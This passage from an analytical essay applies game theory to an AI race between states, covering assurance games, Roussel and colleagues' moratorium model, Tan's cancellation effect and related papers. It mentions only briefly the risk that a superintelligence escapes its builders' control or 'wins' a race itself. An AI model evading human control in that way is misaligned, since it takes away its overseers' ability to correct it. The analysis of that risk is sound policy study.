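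- War: a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it finishes, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons. The racer is safe only if its rivals don't grasp the stakes, if it can hide an enormous project, or if they think they can still win. The premises rule out ignorance, the scale makes secrecy unlikely, and rivals who think they can win make for a close race.
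- Loss of control: a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. A sudden jump leaves very little time to adapt control methods, and a race diverts resources from developing them.
- Concentration of power: the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. An American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

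They conclude that a state whose rival has halted would rather halt too, which puts J above B. A state would still find it intolerable to be at the mercy of a rival that is racing, so R stays above E. Together, these preferences make the game an assurance game.

This conclusion depends largely on the survival premise. A state that only wants to survive gains nothing by winning that it wouldn't have under a joint halt, so even a small risk makes breakout the worse choice. A state that also wants wealth or dominance might accept that risk. The war premise is also open to some doubt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting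 a war.

Katzke and Futerman add that states needn't be nearly certain of each other, because joint restraint is so much better than a race. The payoffs that fit their argument are 10 for J, 2 for B, 1 for R and 0 for E, which require only 1/9, or 11%, confidence. (Their printed table seems to have the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make halting best whatever the other did.)

Another example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and is 90% sure of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as extinction. A government that cares only about survival will build, because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% one. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would too. Joint restraint is still the best outcome, but breaking out is only slightly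 worse, while exposure is far worse than racing. So a wide gap between J and R doesn't guarantee a low threshold.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives an assurance game without assuming that states care only about survival. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Winning is worth 1, losing to a rival that controls its AI is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −K to everyone. The safety level s, the chance that the winner keeps control, is the same in a race as in a lone breakout. Breaking out alone is worth s − (1 − s)K, so a joint halt is better when (1 − s)K > s. If K is 1, the risk of catastrophe, 1 − s, must be above 50%, as Ash says. The threshold falls to 10% if K is 9 and to 1% if K is 99.

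This is a good answer to Ash, but it makes agreement look easier than it is. In this model the confidence needed is s/((1 − s)K). With K at 9, that is 100% at a 10% risk, 63% at 15% and 44% at 20%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also correctly notes that fear of losing can't turn an assurance game into a dilemma, since the payoff from losing affects neither J nor B. But that fear does raise the confidence needed. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%.

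Two other arguments from 2026 lead to a similar conclusion. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security), Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But each state controls only its own restraint, so in an assurance game restraint is rational only if each is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game, in which hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The stag in their comparison stands partly for preventing mistakes, such as reckless military use of AI or overestimating the other side's threat. Two states could cooperate on preventing such mistakes while continuing to develop AI.

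### Danger that builds up

In the models so far, the danger has been a fixed loss or a single gamble. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, considers danger that accumulates. Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. The situation gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons that come out of AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Adding cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI with goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation.

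A government that considers only the next round of racing may accept a 3% chance of catastrophe for a better chance of winning, and so see a prisoner's dilemma. If each of 20 rounds carries that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 46%, and a government that considers the whole race may see an assurance game instead.

Root's finding on repetition seems to conflict with Abraham and colleagues' finding that repeated play can sustain restraint. Repetition helps in their model because the threat of future racing deters breakout, and it helps most when players are patient and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Without those conditions, more rounds may only give players more chances to do harm. Root also describes the cooperation as supporting nonproliferation, or keeping the technology from spreading. Two leading states could agree to that and still keep their own programmes, so this cooperation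 isn't evidence for a halt.

### Testing the assumptions

Much of the disagreement is about whether a state that broke out alone would be safe. Competition is one of the main reasons people give for expecting recklessness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. But if rivalry causes the danger, a state whose rivals have halted can take its time, which makes breakout more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, since a lone team in it has no reason to accept any risk.

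If K stays at 9 in the LessWrong model but a lone developer faces an 8% risk of catastrophe, breakout is worth 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2, which is better than the 0 from a joint halt. If the risk in a race is 15%, racing is worth −1.35 and exposure −1.64, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk in a race is 20%, racing is worth −1.8, less than exposure, so the game is chicken. J stays above B only if superintelligence is dangerous even to a developer that isn't in a hurry. That is plausible while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but it doesn't follow from the dangers of racing.

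James Fearon, in a chapter of the same RAND collection, questions whether victory would be decisive. He doubts that AGI would allow either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such a system under real conditions and an opponent could use decoys, disconnect its systems or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, W is smaller than supporters of a race believe, and a smaller loss from catastrophe would be enough to make restraint stable. Both the argument for racing and Katzke and Futerman's criticism of it would then lose their starting premise.

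Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability whether or not they are true. The evidence on those beliefs is mixed. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents. The LessWrong essay mentions a speech in which Xi referred to loss of control, and notes that Amodei and Musk both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. But the heads of AI companies don't decide for governments, and a leader can be concerned without believing the risk is high enough to put J above B. With K at 9, a leader who thinks the risk is 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true risk is 30%.

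Leaders may also value winning more for personal reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that someone in power might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. That would make K smaller, because K is measured relative to the value of winning.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment of the risks and benefits, and they acknowledge as a limitation that the countries' perceptions may differ. The United States and China each see the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). They may not rank the four outcomes alike. A coalition and its outsiders are even less likely to do so, since some outsiders may have stayed out because they rank the outcomes differently.

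### When the coalition and the outsider are in different games

Suppose the coalition ranks the outcomes as in an assurance game, while the outsider ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, from its best outcome to its worst. The coalition's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Outsider halts | Outsider races |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition halts** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
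| **Coalition races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The outsider gets 3 rather than 2 by racing if the coalition halts, and 1 rather than 0 if the coalition races, so it will race in either case. The coalition can work this out, so it will race too, getting 1 instead of 0. The outsider's prisoner's dilemma payoffs therefore make mutual racing the only equilibrium, even though the coalition would halt if it expected the outsider to, and both players would prefer a joint halt.

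Merely suspecting that the outsider is in a dilemma can have the same effect. In this example, the coalition needs to be at least 50% confident that the outsider will halt before it halts itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the outsider is in an assurance game, and that such an outsider would halt 80% of the time. An outsider in a dilemma never halts, so the overall chance of a halt is 48% and the coalition races. An outsider that would have been glad to halt can anticipate this, so it races too.

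Better communication would help with that kind of suspicion, but not with a real dilemma. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If rivals believed this, they would fear exposure less, so E would rise and a rival in an assurance game would need less confidence before it halted. A rival in a dilemma would still prefer breakout to a joint halt. Monitoring alone doesn't change that preference either, although it can make a penalty possible.

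Restraint therefore needs a further incentive that makes a joint halt worth more to the outsider or a breakout worth less. In the example, the change has to exceed 1 point. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes such an incentive. Salib expects China to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and so wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

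A penalty's effect depends on both its size and when it applies. A penalty of 1.2 points that applies only while the coalition is halting lowers B from 3 to 1.8. That puts the outsider in an assurance game, but it still needs to be 83% sure that the coalition will halt before it halts too. If the same penalty also applies when both are racing, R drops to −0.2, below the exposure payoff of 0, and the outsider does best to halt whatever the coalition does. But the coalition would then have to punish the outsider for racing while racing itself, and the outsider may not believe that it would.

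## When the front-runner halts and the laggard does not

In the last example, the coalition and the outsider were in different games because of the numbers used. Roussel and colleagues show that a difference in capability can have the same effect. The two states in their model want the same things and fear the same catastrophe, but one is ahead. That lead alone can make restraint the best choice for the front-runner while the laggard does better by racing. A coalition that includes the leading developers would be the front-runner, and an outsider would be the laggard.

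### How the lead sets the odds

Each state chooses once between pausing and racing. A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, so if it wins, its AI is certain to be safe. A state that races has an s of 0.85, so if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the loser's AI never runs. Roussel and colleagues allow only two safety levels because they think governments choose policies this coarsely.

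The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and GDP in one number, which is 0 when the states are level. If both make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ stands for technological uncertainty. This is a logistic curve, which starts at 50% for level states and climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. With σ = 0.1, the front-runner wins 73% of the time at a gap of 0.1, 88% at 0.2 and 95% at 0.3.

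A state that races while its rival pauses gains 1 − s, or 0.15, of extra capability. If the front-runner is 0.2 ahead and only the laggard races, the effective gap shrinks to 0.05 and the front-runner's chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%. If only the front-runner races, its chance rises to 97%. If the two states are level and only one races, that state wins 82% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But the two states' chances of building it always add up to 100%, so one of them always does. In the formulas, σ works more like luck, because a larger σ makes the result depend less on who is ahead and who is racing. Luck played a similar part in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

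A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −K. A state's expected payoff is therefore

P(win) × [own s − (1 − own s)K] + P(lose) × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)K]

Take two states that are level in the race, with W = 1 and K = 2. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so J is 0.5. For a state that races alone, winning is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, and it wins 82% of the time, so B is 0.45. If both race, each gets R = 0.13, and a state that pauses alone gets E = −0.06. This is an assurance game, and by the confidence formula each state will pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the other will.

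### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A state pauses when K is above the value at which pausing and racing have equal payoffs. Each of the two states has two such thresholds, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. In the table, g = e^((1 − s)/σ) is the factor by which racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a paused rival. It is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

| | Pauses against a pausing rival if K is at least | Pauses against a racing rival if K is at least |
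|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner** | W(1 − 1/g)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(g − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| **Laggard** | W(1 − 1/g)P/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(g − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

The two rows are the same except that the front-runner's has 1 − P where the laggard's has P. Each term is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, which is the chance a state can try to take by racing. If the front-runner already wins 88% of the time, it can gain at most 12 percentage points, while the laggard can gain up to 88, so deterring the laggard takes a worse catastrophe.

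With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are as follows. "Any" means that the state pauses even if K is zero.

| Gap | Front-runner, if laggard pauses | Front-runner, if laggard races | Laggard, if front-runner pauses | Laggard, if front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any | 1.35 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.3 | Any | Any | 3.9 | 17.8 |

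When states are level in the race, each will pause if the other pauses, once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each will pause even if the other keeps racing only once a catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad. At a gap of 0.2, once K passes 1.35, the front-runner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, but the laggard joins the pause only when K is above 3.6.

### Four strategic worlds

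Roussel and colleagues sort the possible combinations into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are equilibria.

| World | Equilibrium | K for level states | K at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | None | 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

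Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma and some races in which only one state is in a dilemma. At a gap of 0.2 and K = 1, the front-runner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races either way, so the front-runner races too. Here the lead is enough to produce the mixed game from the end of the last section.

Subversion is the world in which a coalition halts and an outsider doesn't. These are the payoffs at a gap of 0.2 with K = 2.5, the front-runner's first:

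| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.18 |
| **Front-runner races** | 0.46, −0.33 | 0.37, −0.27 |

The front-runner does better by pausing whether or not the laggard does. Knowing this, the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.18. The front-runner would prefer that both pause, but it still gets 0.48 by pausing alone, compared with 0.37 if it races too. Its pause also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% if both race to about 6% (15% of 38%).

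If K is 5, a joint pause is worth 0.12 to the laggard, winning a race 0.10, and breakout 0.04, so the laggard joins the pause. It needs little trust to do so, because it can work out that the front-runner would pause anyway.

### What a larger lead changes

A larger lead makes it easier for the coalition to pause and harder for the outsider to join. As the gap grows from 0 to 0.2, the front-runner's threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 1.35, while the laggard's threshold for joining rises from 1.6 to 3.6. A coalition that is far ahead can therefore pause first, but it can't count on the outsider to follow.

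The front-runner's lead increases the laggard's incentive to race only up to a limit. With these values of W and σ, the laggard's threshold for joining never rises above about 4.2, however far behind it is. Racing multiplies a distant laggard's small chance of winning by at most 4.5, and when K is high enough, that larger chance of a risky win is worth less than a much smaller chance of a safe one.

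The size of the lead also changes what kind of help a coalition needs. Trust disappears as a separate world once the lead exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that racing is worth. Reassurance can therefore help when the lead is small, but when it is larger, a laggard in Subversion races despite being certain that the front-runner will pause.

Making defeat less bad does help. If W were 0.7 instead of 1, a laggard 0.2 behind would join once K reached 2.2, so the example with K = 2.5 would end in a joint pause. A coalition might lower W by promising to share the benefits of AI, provided the outsider believed the promise. More luck would have a similar effect, though a coalition can't do much about it. With σ = 0.2 and W back at 1, the threshold for K is about 1.6.

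It is hard to tell which row of the table describes the real world, because a gap of 0.2 has no equivalent in months or computing power, and its meaning depends on σ, which nobody can measure either. The direction of the effect is more believable than any particular threshold, because it follows from the front-runner having less left to gain.

### Whether states see more danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising. As evidence of concern among experts, they cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems and attracted more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite 2023 polls, including one in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned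 that AI might cause human extinction.

As evidence about governments, Roussel and colleagues cite steps taken in 2023 and 2024. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on catastrophic risks, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the conditions for a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume.

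More recent polls support the claim about the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development, not stop it.

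The evidence about governments is weaker, because none of those steps required a state to give up much speed. A government with a K of 1 could share test results, sign a declaration, open a safety institute and still race. A state accepting a real delay would be better evidence that K had passed a threshold.

Recent statements from the front-runner suggest the opposite. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". In this model, those statements correspond to a very low risk and a W close to 1. Later that month, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks, which Berkowitz reports were due to begin by November. The talks are some evidence of concern, but states can discuss a danger without slowing down.

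In *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Trump also gives America's large lead over China as a reason not to slow down. This is consistent with the model if he thinks the risk is negligible. With no risk of catastrophe, a front-runner that is 0.2 ahead raises its chance of winning by racing instead of pausing, from 62% to 88% if the laggard races and from 88% to 97% if the laggard pauses. A lead makes restraint easier only for a state that already takes the danger seriously.

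Roussel and colleagues concede much of this in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. They write that states have not necessarily crossed the threshold, and that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still rate the benefits of racing above the costs. A commenter on the essay doubts that China is in this race, arguing that its policy documents show more interest in spreading cheap models through industry. If that is right, the laggard cares less about winning than the model assumes, and a joint pause would be easier to reach. The evidence shows growing alarm among experts and the public but doesn't establish that the leaders who would have to order a halt share it.

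### A pause that can still win

The most serious problem with applying these results to a halting coalition is that a pausing state can still win the race. It wins 18% of the time against an equally capable state that races. If both states pause, one of them is certain to build a superintelligence, and that superintelligence is certain to be safe. Roussel and colleagues call mutual pausing a moratorium and describe pausing as a temporary halt to development. In their formulas, however, pausing means building slowly with every precaution, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a halt.

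In the model, a joint pause leaves each state's chance of winning the same as in a joint race and removes the risk, so it is better for both states than racing, whatever the gap. The only question is whether the pause is stable. A joint halt is less obviously attractive, because nobody wins. At a gap of 0.2, the front-runner gets 0.88 from a joint pause, nearly as much as from certain victory. At K = 1, a joint race is worth 0.60 to it, so it would prefer the race to a joint halt if it valued a world without superintelligence at only 0.5.

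The difference also affects a coalition that stops alone. In the Subversion example, the front-runner's payoff of 0.48 depends on its 62% chance of winning, which it would lose if it really stopped. The danger of catastrophe might not deter racing either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a catastrophic loss borne equally by all players cancels out of the decision to race.

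The model also assumes that careful builders always keep control, which is exactly what supporters of a halt tend to doubt.

The chance of winning without trying comes from the curve chosen to turn effort into success. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two such curves. If success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, a side that makes no effort loses everything as soon as the other makes any. If it depends on the difference, which gives the logistic curve, that side keeps something. In one of his examples, it keeps 6.7% against an opponent that values the prize four times as highly and fights for it.

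Hirshleifer preferred the difference because a victor has trouble finding and extracting all the spoils, so a defeated country seldom loses everything. That is a good reason to give the loser a share of the prize, but the model already does this through 1 − W. His reason doesn't explain how a developer that has stopped work could finish first.

The choice of curve can also determine whether restraint is stable. Hirshleifer found that under the ratio rule, two sides making no effort are never in equilibrium, because the slightest effort by one raises its success from 50% to 100%. This suggests that resuming even a little development is more tempting when everyone has stopped than when everyone is building carefully. It doesn't prove that a joint halt would fail, because his contests carry no risk of catastrophe.

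### More outsiders, more rounds and different beliefs

Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a stable moratorium. Hirshleifer gives a version of the logistic curve for any number of players, so we can check one case. Suppose a coalition pauses with two outsiders each 0.2 behind it, and W = 1, σ = 0.1 and K = 5 as before. A lone outsider would join the pause. With two, both joining is an equilibrium, but so is both racing. An outsider that expects the other to pause joins if K is above about 3.6, but one that expects the other to race joins only if K is above 5.2. So even when the front-runner is certain to pause, the outsiders may race because they don't trust each other to join.

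The single round is another limitation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and a paused firm has zero speed, so its capability stays fixed while its rival gains. In one of their examples, a leader slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe for good. If the rival never slows, the leader's payoff from slowing and then racing is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing from the start. The leader's first move is the same in both cases, so a model that stops after one move can't distinguish them.

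A single-round model also holds the gap between the front-runner and the laggard fixed. A real lead would shrink during a halt, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) counts the months a leader could stop and still be ahead.

Both states in Roussel and colleagues' model also hold the same beliefs about the danger. Suppose instead that one of two equally advanced states thinks its own racing carries a 5% risk rather than 15%, for the same gain in speed. K would then have to exceed 6.8, rather than 1.6, to keep that state in a joint pause. If its rival is racing, believing that the rival is reckless gives the state another reason to win the race, not a reason to pause, because the loser's AI does no harm in this model.

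That last assumption is also doubtful, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, since a state that lost the race might carry on and build its own superintelligence. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower carries on after the leader arrives, and its weaker safety practices mean that it could separately cause a global catastrophe. If a laggard did the same in the Subversion example, the chance of catastrophe could be well above 6%, unless the winner stopped the laggard.

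## Whether a danger everyone shares restrains a racer

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a high enough cost of catastrophe (K) makes a state pause even when its rival is racing, because the pausing state may still win with a safe AI. A coalition that has really halted can't win. If an outsider is going to build a superintelligence anyway, the coalition faces the danger whether it halts or not, so it is less clear why a greater danger should keep it from racing.

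David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first circulated in December 2025, revised in May 2026) that a shared danger wouldn't restrain a racer. The paper borrows from real options theory, the branch of finance that values the right to delay an investment. That theory usually predicts that investors will wait when a mistake would be costly. Tan finds that they won't wait if a rival can take the prize first and a mistake by either hurts both.

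### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states are already racing to deploy AGI. The prize's value, Z, moves randomly over continuous time. The chance that a deployed AGI is safe, s, rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first state to deploy pays a cost I, and takes the whole prize if its AGI is safe. If it isn't, both states lose D. K is D divided by Z, because it measures the loss against a safe win worth 1. Tan allows the second state a share of the prize but sets it at about zero, which corresponds to a winner's advantage (W) of 1.

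- Deploying first is worth sZ − (1 − s)D − I.
- Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −(1 − s)D.

The term −(1 − s)D is in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever sZ exceeds I, however large the damage D from a catastrophe is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The probability of a catastrophe still matters a little, because an unsafe AGI earns no prize.

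Suppose I is 1, s is 0.85, Z is 3 and D is 20. Deploying first is worth 2.55 − 3 − 1 = −1.45 and waiting is worth −3, so deploying is better by 1.55. If D is 100, the payoffs are −13.45 and −15, and deploying is still better by 1.55.

A state without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth 0, so it would hold back until the prize reached (I + (1 − s)D)/s, or 4.7 when D is 20. States in a race deploy once the prize reaches I/s, or 1.2. When the prize is worth between 1.2 and 4.7, a range Tan calls the suicide region, they deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had.

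Raising D to 100 lifts the top of the region to 18.8 and leaves the bottom at 1.2. With the extra danger, more of the deployments that would have happened anyway are not worth the risk, though neither state is keener to deploy. Someone choosing for both states would be more cautious still, because they would count D twice. With D at 20, they would wait until the prize reached 8.2.

As Tan acknowledges, these results come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. They therefore hold however the value of the prize changes over time, but they don't show how long a state would wait. Most of the argument also depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately and with the same s. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for another year, s would be higher by then and the expected loss would be smaller.

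### Why nuclear deterrence is different

In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike keeps the status quo, which is worth about 0. A state that strikes risks retaliation. Here s now stands for the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. D appears only in the payoff from striking, so it doesn't cancel out. The prize needed to justify a strike is (I + (1 − s)D)/s, the same as for a developer without a rival, and it rises with D. If a strike had a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 190 in the example.

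With AGI, waiting offers no such protection. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but states in this race would accept the risk because certain defeat seems worse.

The contrast depends on the assumptions about the rival as well as on the technology. In the nuclear case, the rival does nothing unless attacked, while in the AI case, it deploys. A nuclear state certain of an attack within the hour would also gain no safety by waiting. And if two AI developers would each hold back as long as the other did, waiting would preserve the status quo, and a larger D would make them more cautious.

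### Before a race and during one

Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues at RAND, who find that a high enough cost of acceleration can make joint restraint stable. They model the choice before a race begins, while Tan models a race already under way. In the two-by-two game, a player choosing before a race compares a joint halt (J) with breakout (B), and a player already in a race compares racing (R) with being exposed (E).

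The two models agree more than this suggests. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, R exceeds E by 0.2 whether acceleration costs 0.1 or 0.4, so the cost cancels out there too once the rival is racing. The cost deters a country from accelerating only when its rival is holding back. The models disagree mainly about whether the rival's racing is fixed.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone (B) is worth 4, both sides halting (J) is worth 3, both racing (R) is worth 2, and halting alone (E) is worth 0. They then lower R to 1 because racing is so dangerous, and B to 3 because victory may not be decisive. Racing is no longer better than halting against a rival that halts, but it is still better against a rival that races. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival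 is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so.

As evidence that no true AGI race had begun, they pointed to low government investment in frontier models, the movement of researchers between laboratories and countries, and the many models that developers had released for anyone to download. More recent evidence is less reassuring. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own. Although they run companies rather than states, a government deciding whether to halt would have to take their expectations seriously.

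### When the outsider may not arrive

The same cancellation applies to a halting coalition. Let P be the coalition's chance of winning if it races, and suppose it has no chance if it halts. Both sides build at safety level s, so losing to the outsider is worth X = s(1 − W) − (1 − s)K to the coalition.

- If the outsider is certain to build, halting is worth X.
- Racing is worth P[s − (1 − s)K] + (1 − P)X, which simplifies to X + PsW.

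Racing is therefore better by PsW, which does not depend on K. With s = 0.85, W = 1 and P = 0.8, the difference is 0.68 whether K is 1 or 1,000.

Now suppose that the outsider might not succeed. Let q be the chance that it reaches superintelligence before the coalition can respond, and let V be the value to the coalition of a world without superintelligence. Halting is now worth qX + (1 − q)V, while racing is still worth X + PsW. As long as V is more than X, halting is at least as good when

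q ≤ 1 − PsW/(V − X)

K matters again because it lowers X. Halting now gives the coalition a chance of avoiding the danger altogether, and that chance is worth more when the danger is worse. With V = 0.5 and the other values as before, the highest acceptable q is as follows.

| K | Losing to the outsider (X) | Racing | Highest q at which halting is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.53 | None |
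| 2 | −0.30 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 5 | −0.75 | −0.07 | 46% |
| 20 | −3.00 | −2.32 | 81% |

This is a worked illustration, not a published estimate. The payoffs and the value of s follow Roussel and colleagues, while P and V are arbitrary. When K is 1, the coalition races even if q is zero, because racing is worth more than a perfectly secure halt. It will consider halting only when K is above 1.2. When K is 5, it would halt even if the outsider had almost a 50% chance of winning the race.

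The ceiling on q is sensitive to V when K is moderate. If the coalition put no value on a world without superintelligence (V = 0), the ceiling would fall from 46% to 9% at K = 5, but only from 81% to 77% at K = 20. A weaker coalition can tolerate a higher q because it gives up less by halting. With a 40% chance of winning the race instead of 80%, it would accept a q of up to 73% at K = 5.

q covers the whole length of the halt, so a small yearly risk can add up to more than the coalition will accept. At 10% a year, it passes the 46% ceiling in the sixth year. The formula also assumes that a timely response always works and costs nothing. If responding meant a crisis or a war, V would be lower, and so would the ceiling.

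### What else makes the size of the catastrophe matter

Tan accepts that a state would stop racing if reliable monitoring showed that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time. In the formula above, q would be close to zero. But Tan expects monitoring to have the opposite effect near the end of a race, when a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

The size of the catastrophe also matters if the coalition's own racing adds to the danger. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so a second racer adds no danger. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any laboratory. Three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed and treats it as the upper end of a range. If one laboratory almost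 stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk drops to 57%. If all three follow the same rule, the risk drops to 6%.

One party's restraint can make everyone safer even while others continue racing, but none of Gan's laboratories would choose to stop alone. Each considers only the harm to itself, which is a third of the harm its speed does to all three, and slowing down would also reduce its chance of winning. A racing laboratory will accept another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they acted together. Most of that gap comes from competition for the prize rather than from the shared danger. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the multiple is about 7.

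How much a shared danger restrains a coalition depends on how much danger the coalition would add by racing. Suppose an outsider racing alone creates a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the coalition would raise the total to 20% by racing too. With W = 1 and P = 0.8, the coalition does better by halting when K exceeds 12.8, even if the outsider is certain to build.

A difference in safety between the two sides can strengthen or weaken a state's incentive to race. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of deploying first, equal to D times the difference in safety. In the earlier example, deploying first was better by 1.55. If the rival's AGI has only a 75% chance of being safe, deploying first is better by 3.55 when D is 20 and by 11.55 when D is 100. In this case, a worse catastrophe makes the state race harder. Tan notes that Dario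 Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified building AI on the grounds that they would handle it more responsibly than others, although they can't all be the safest.

The premium is negative if an outsider without competitors would be the safer builder. For example, if D is 20 and the outsider would reach 95% safety, against the coalition's 85% in a race, the coalition does better by waiting. A 2023 essay in TIME similarly argued that rushing can be the losing move with AI, because the winner may be the AI itself, whereas somebody can win an ordinary arms race. The essay lists the safety a developer gains by going slower as one of the factors that decide whether rushing is a mistake.

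Delay is valuable if it gives safety research time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level of capability. They add that testing a system for danger achieves little if the developer can't stop when the tests go badly.

Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of delay and reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced of two firms is ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so they share the danger, as in Tan's model. But the outcome depends on how high the risk is. Suppose safety research advances at half a firm's top speed, and a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate 2 and lowers its rival's at rate 1.

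- If the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown to the pace of safety research.
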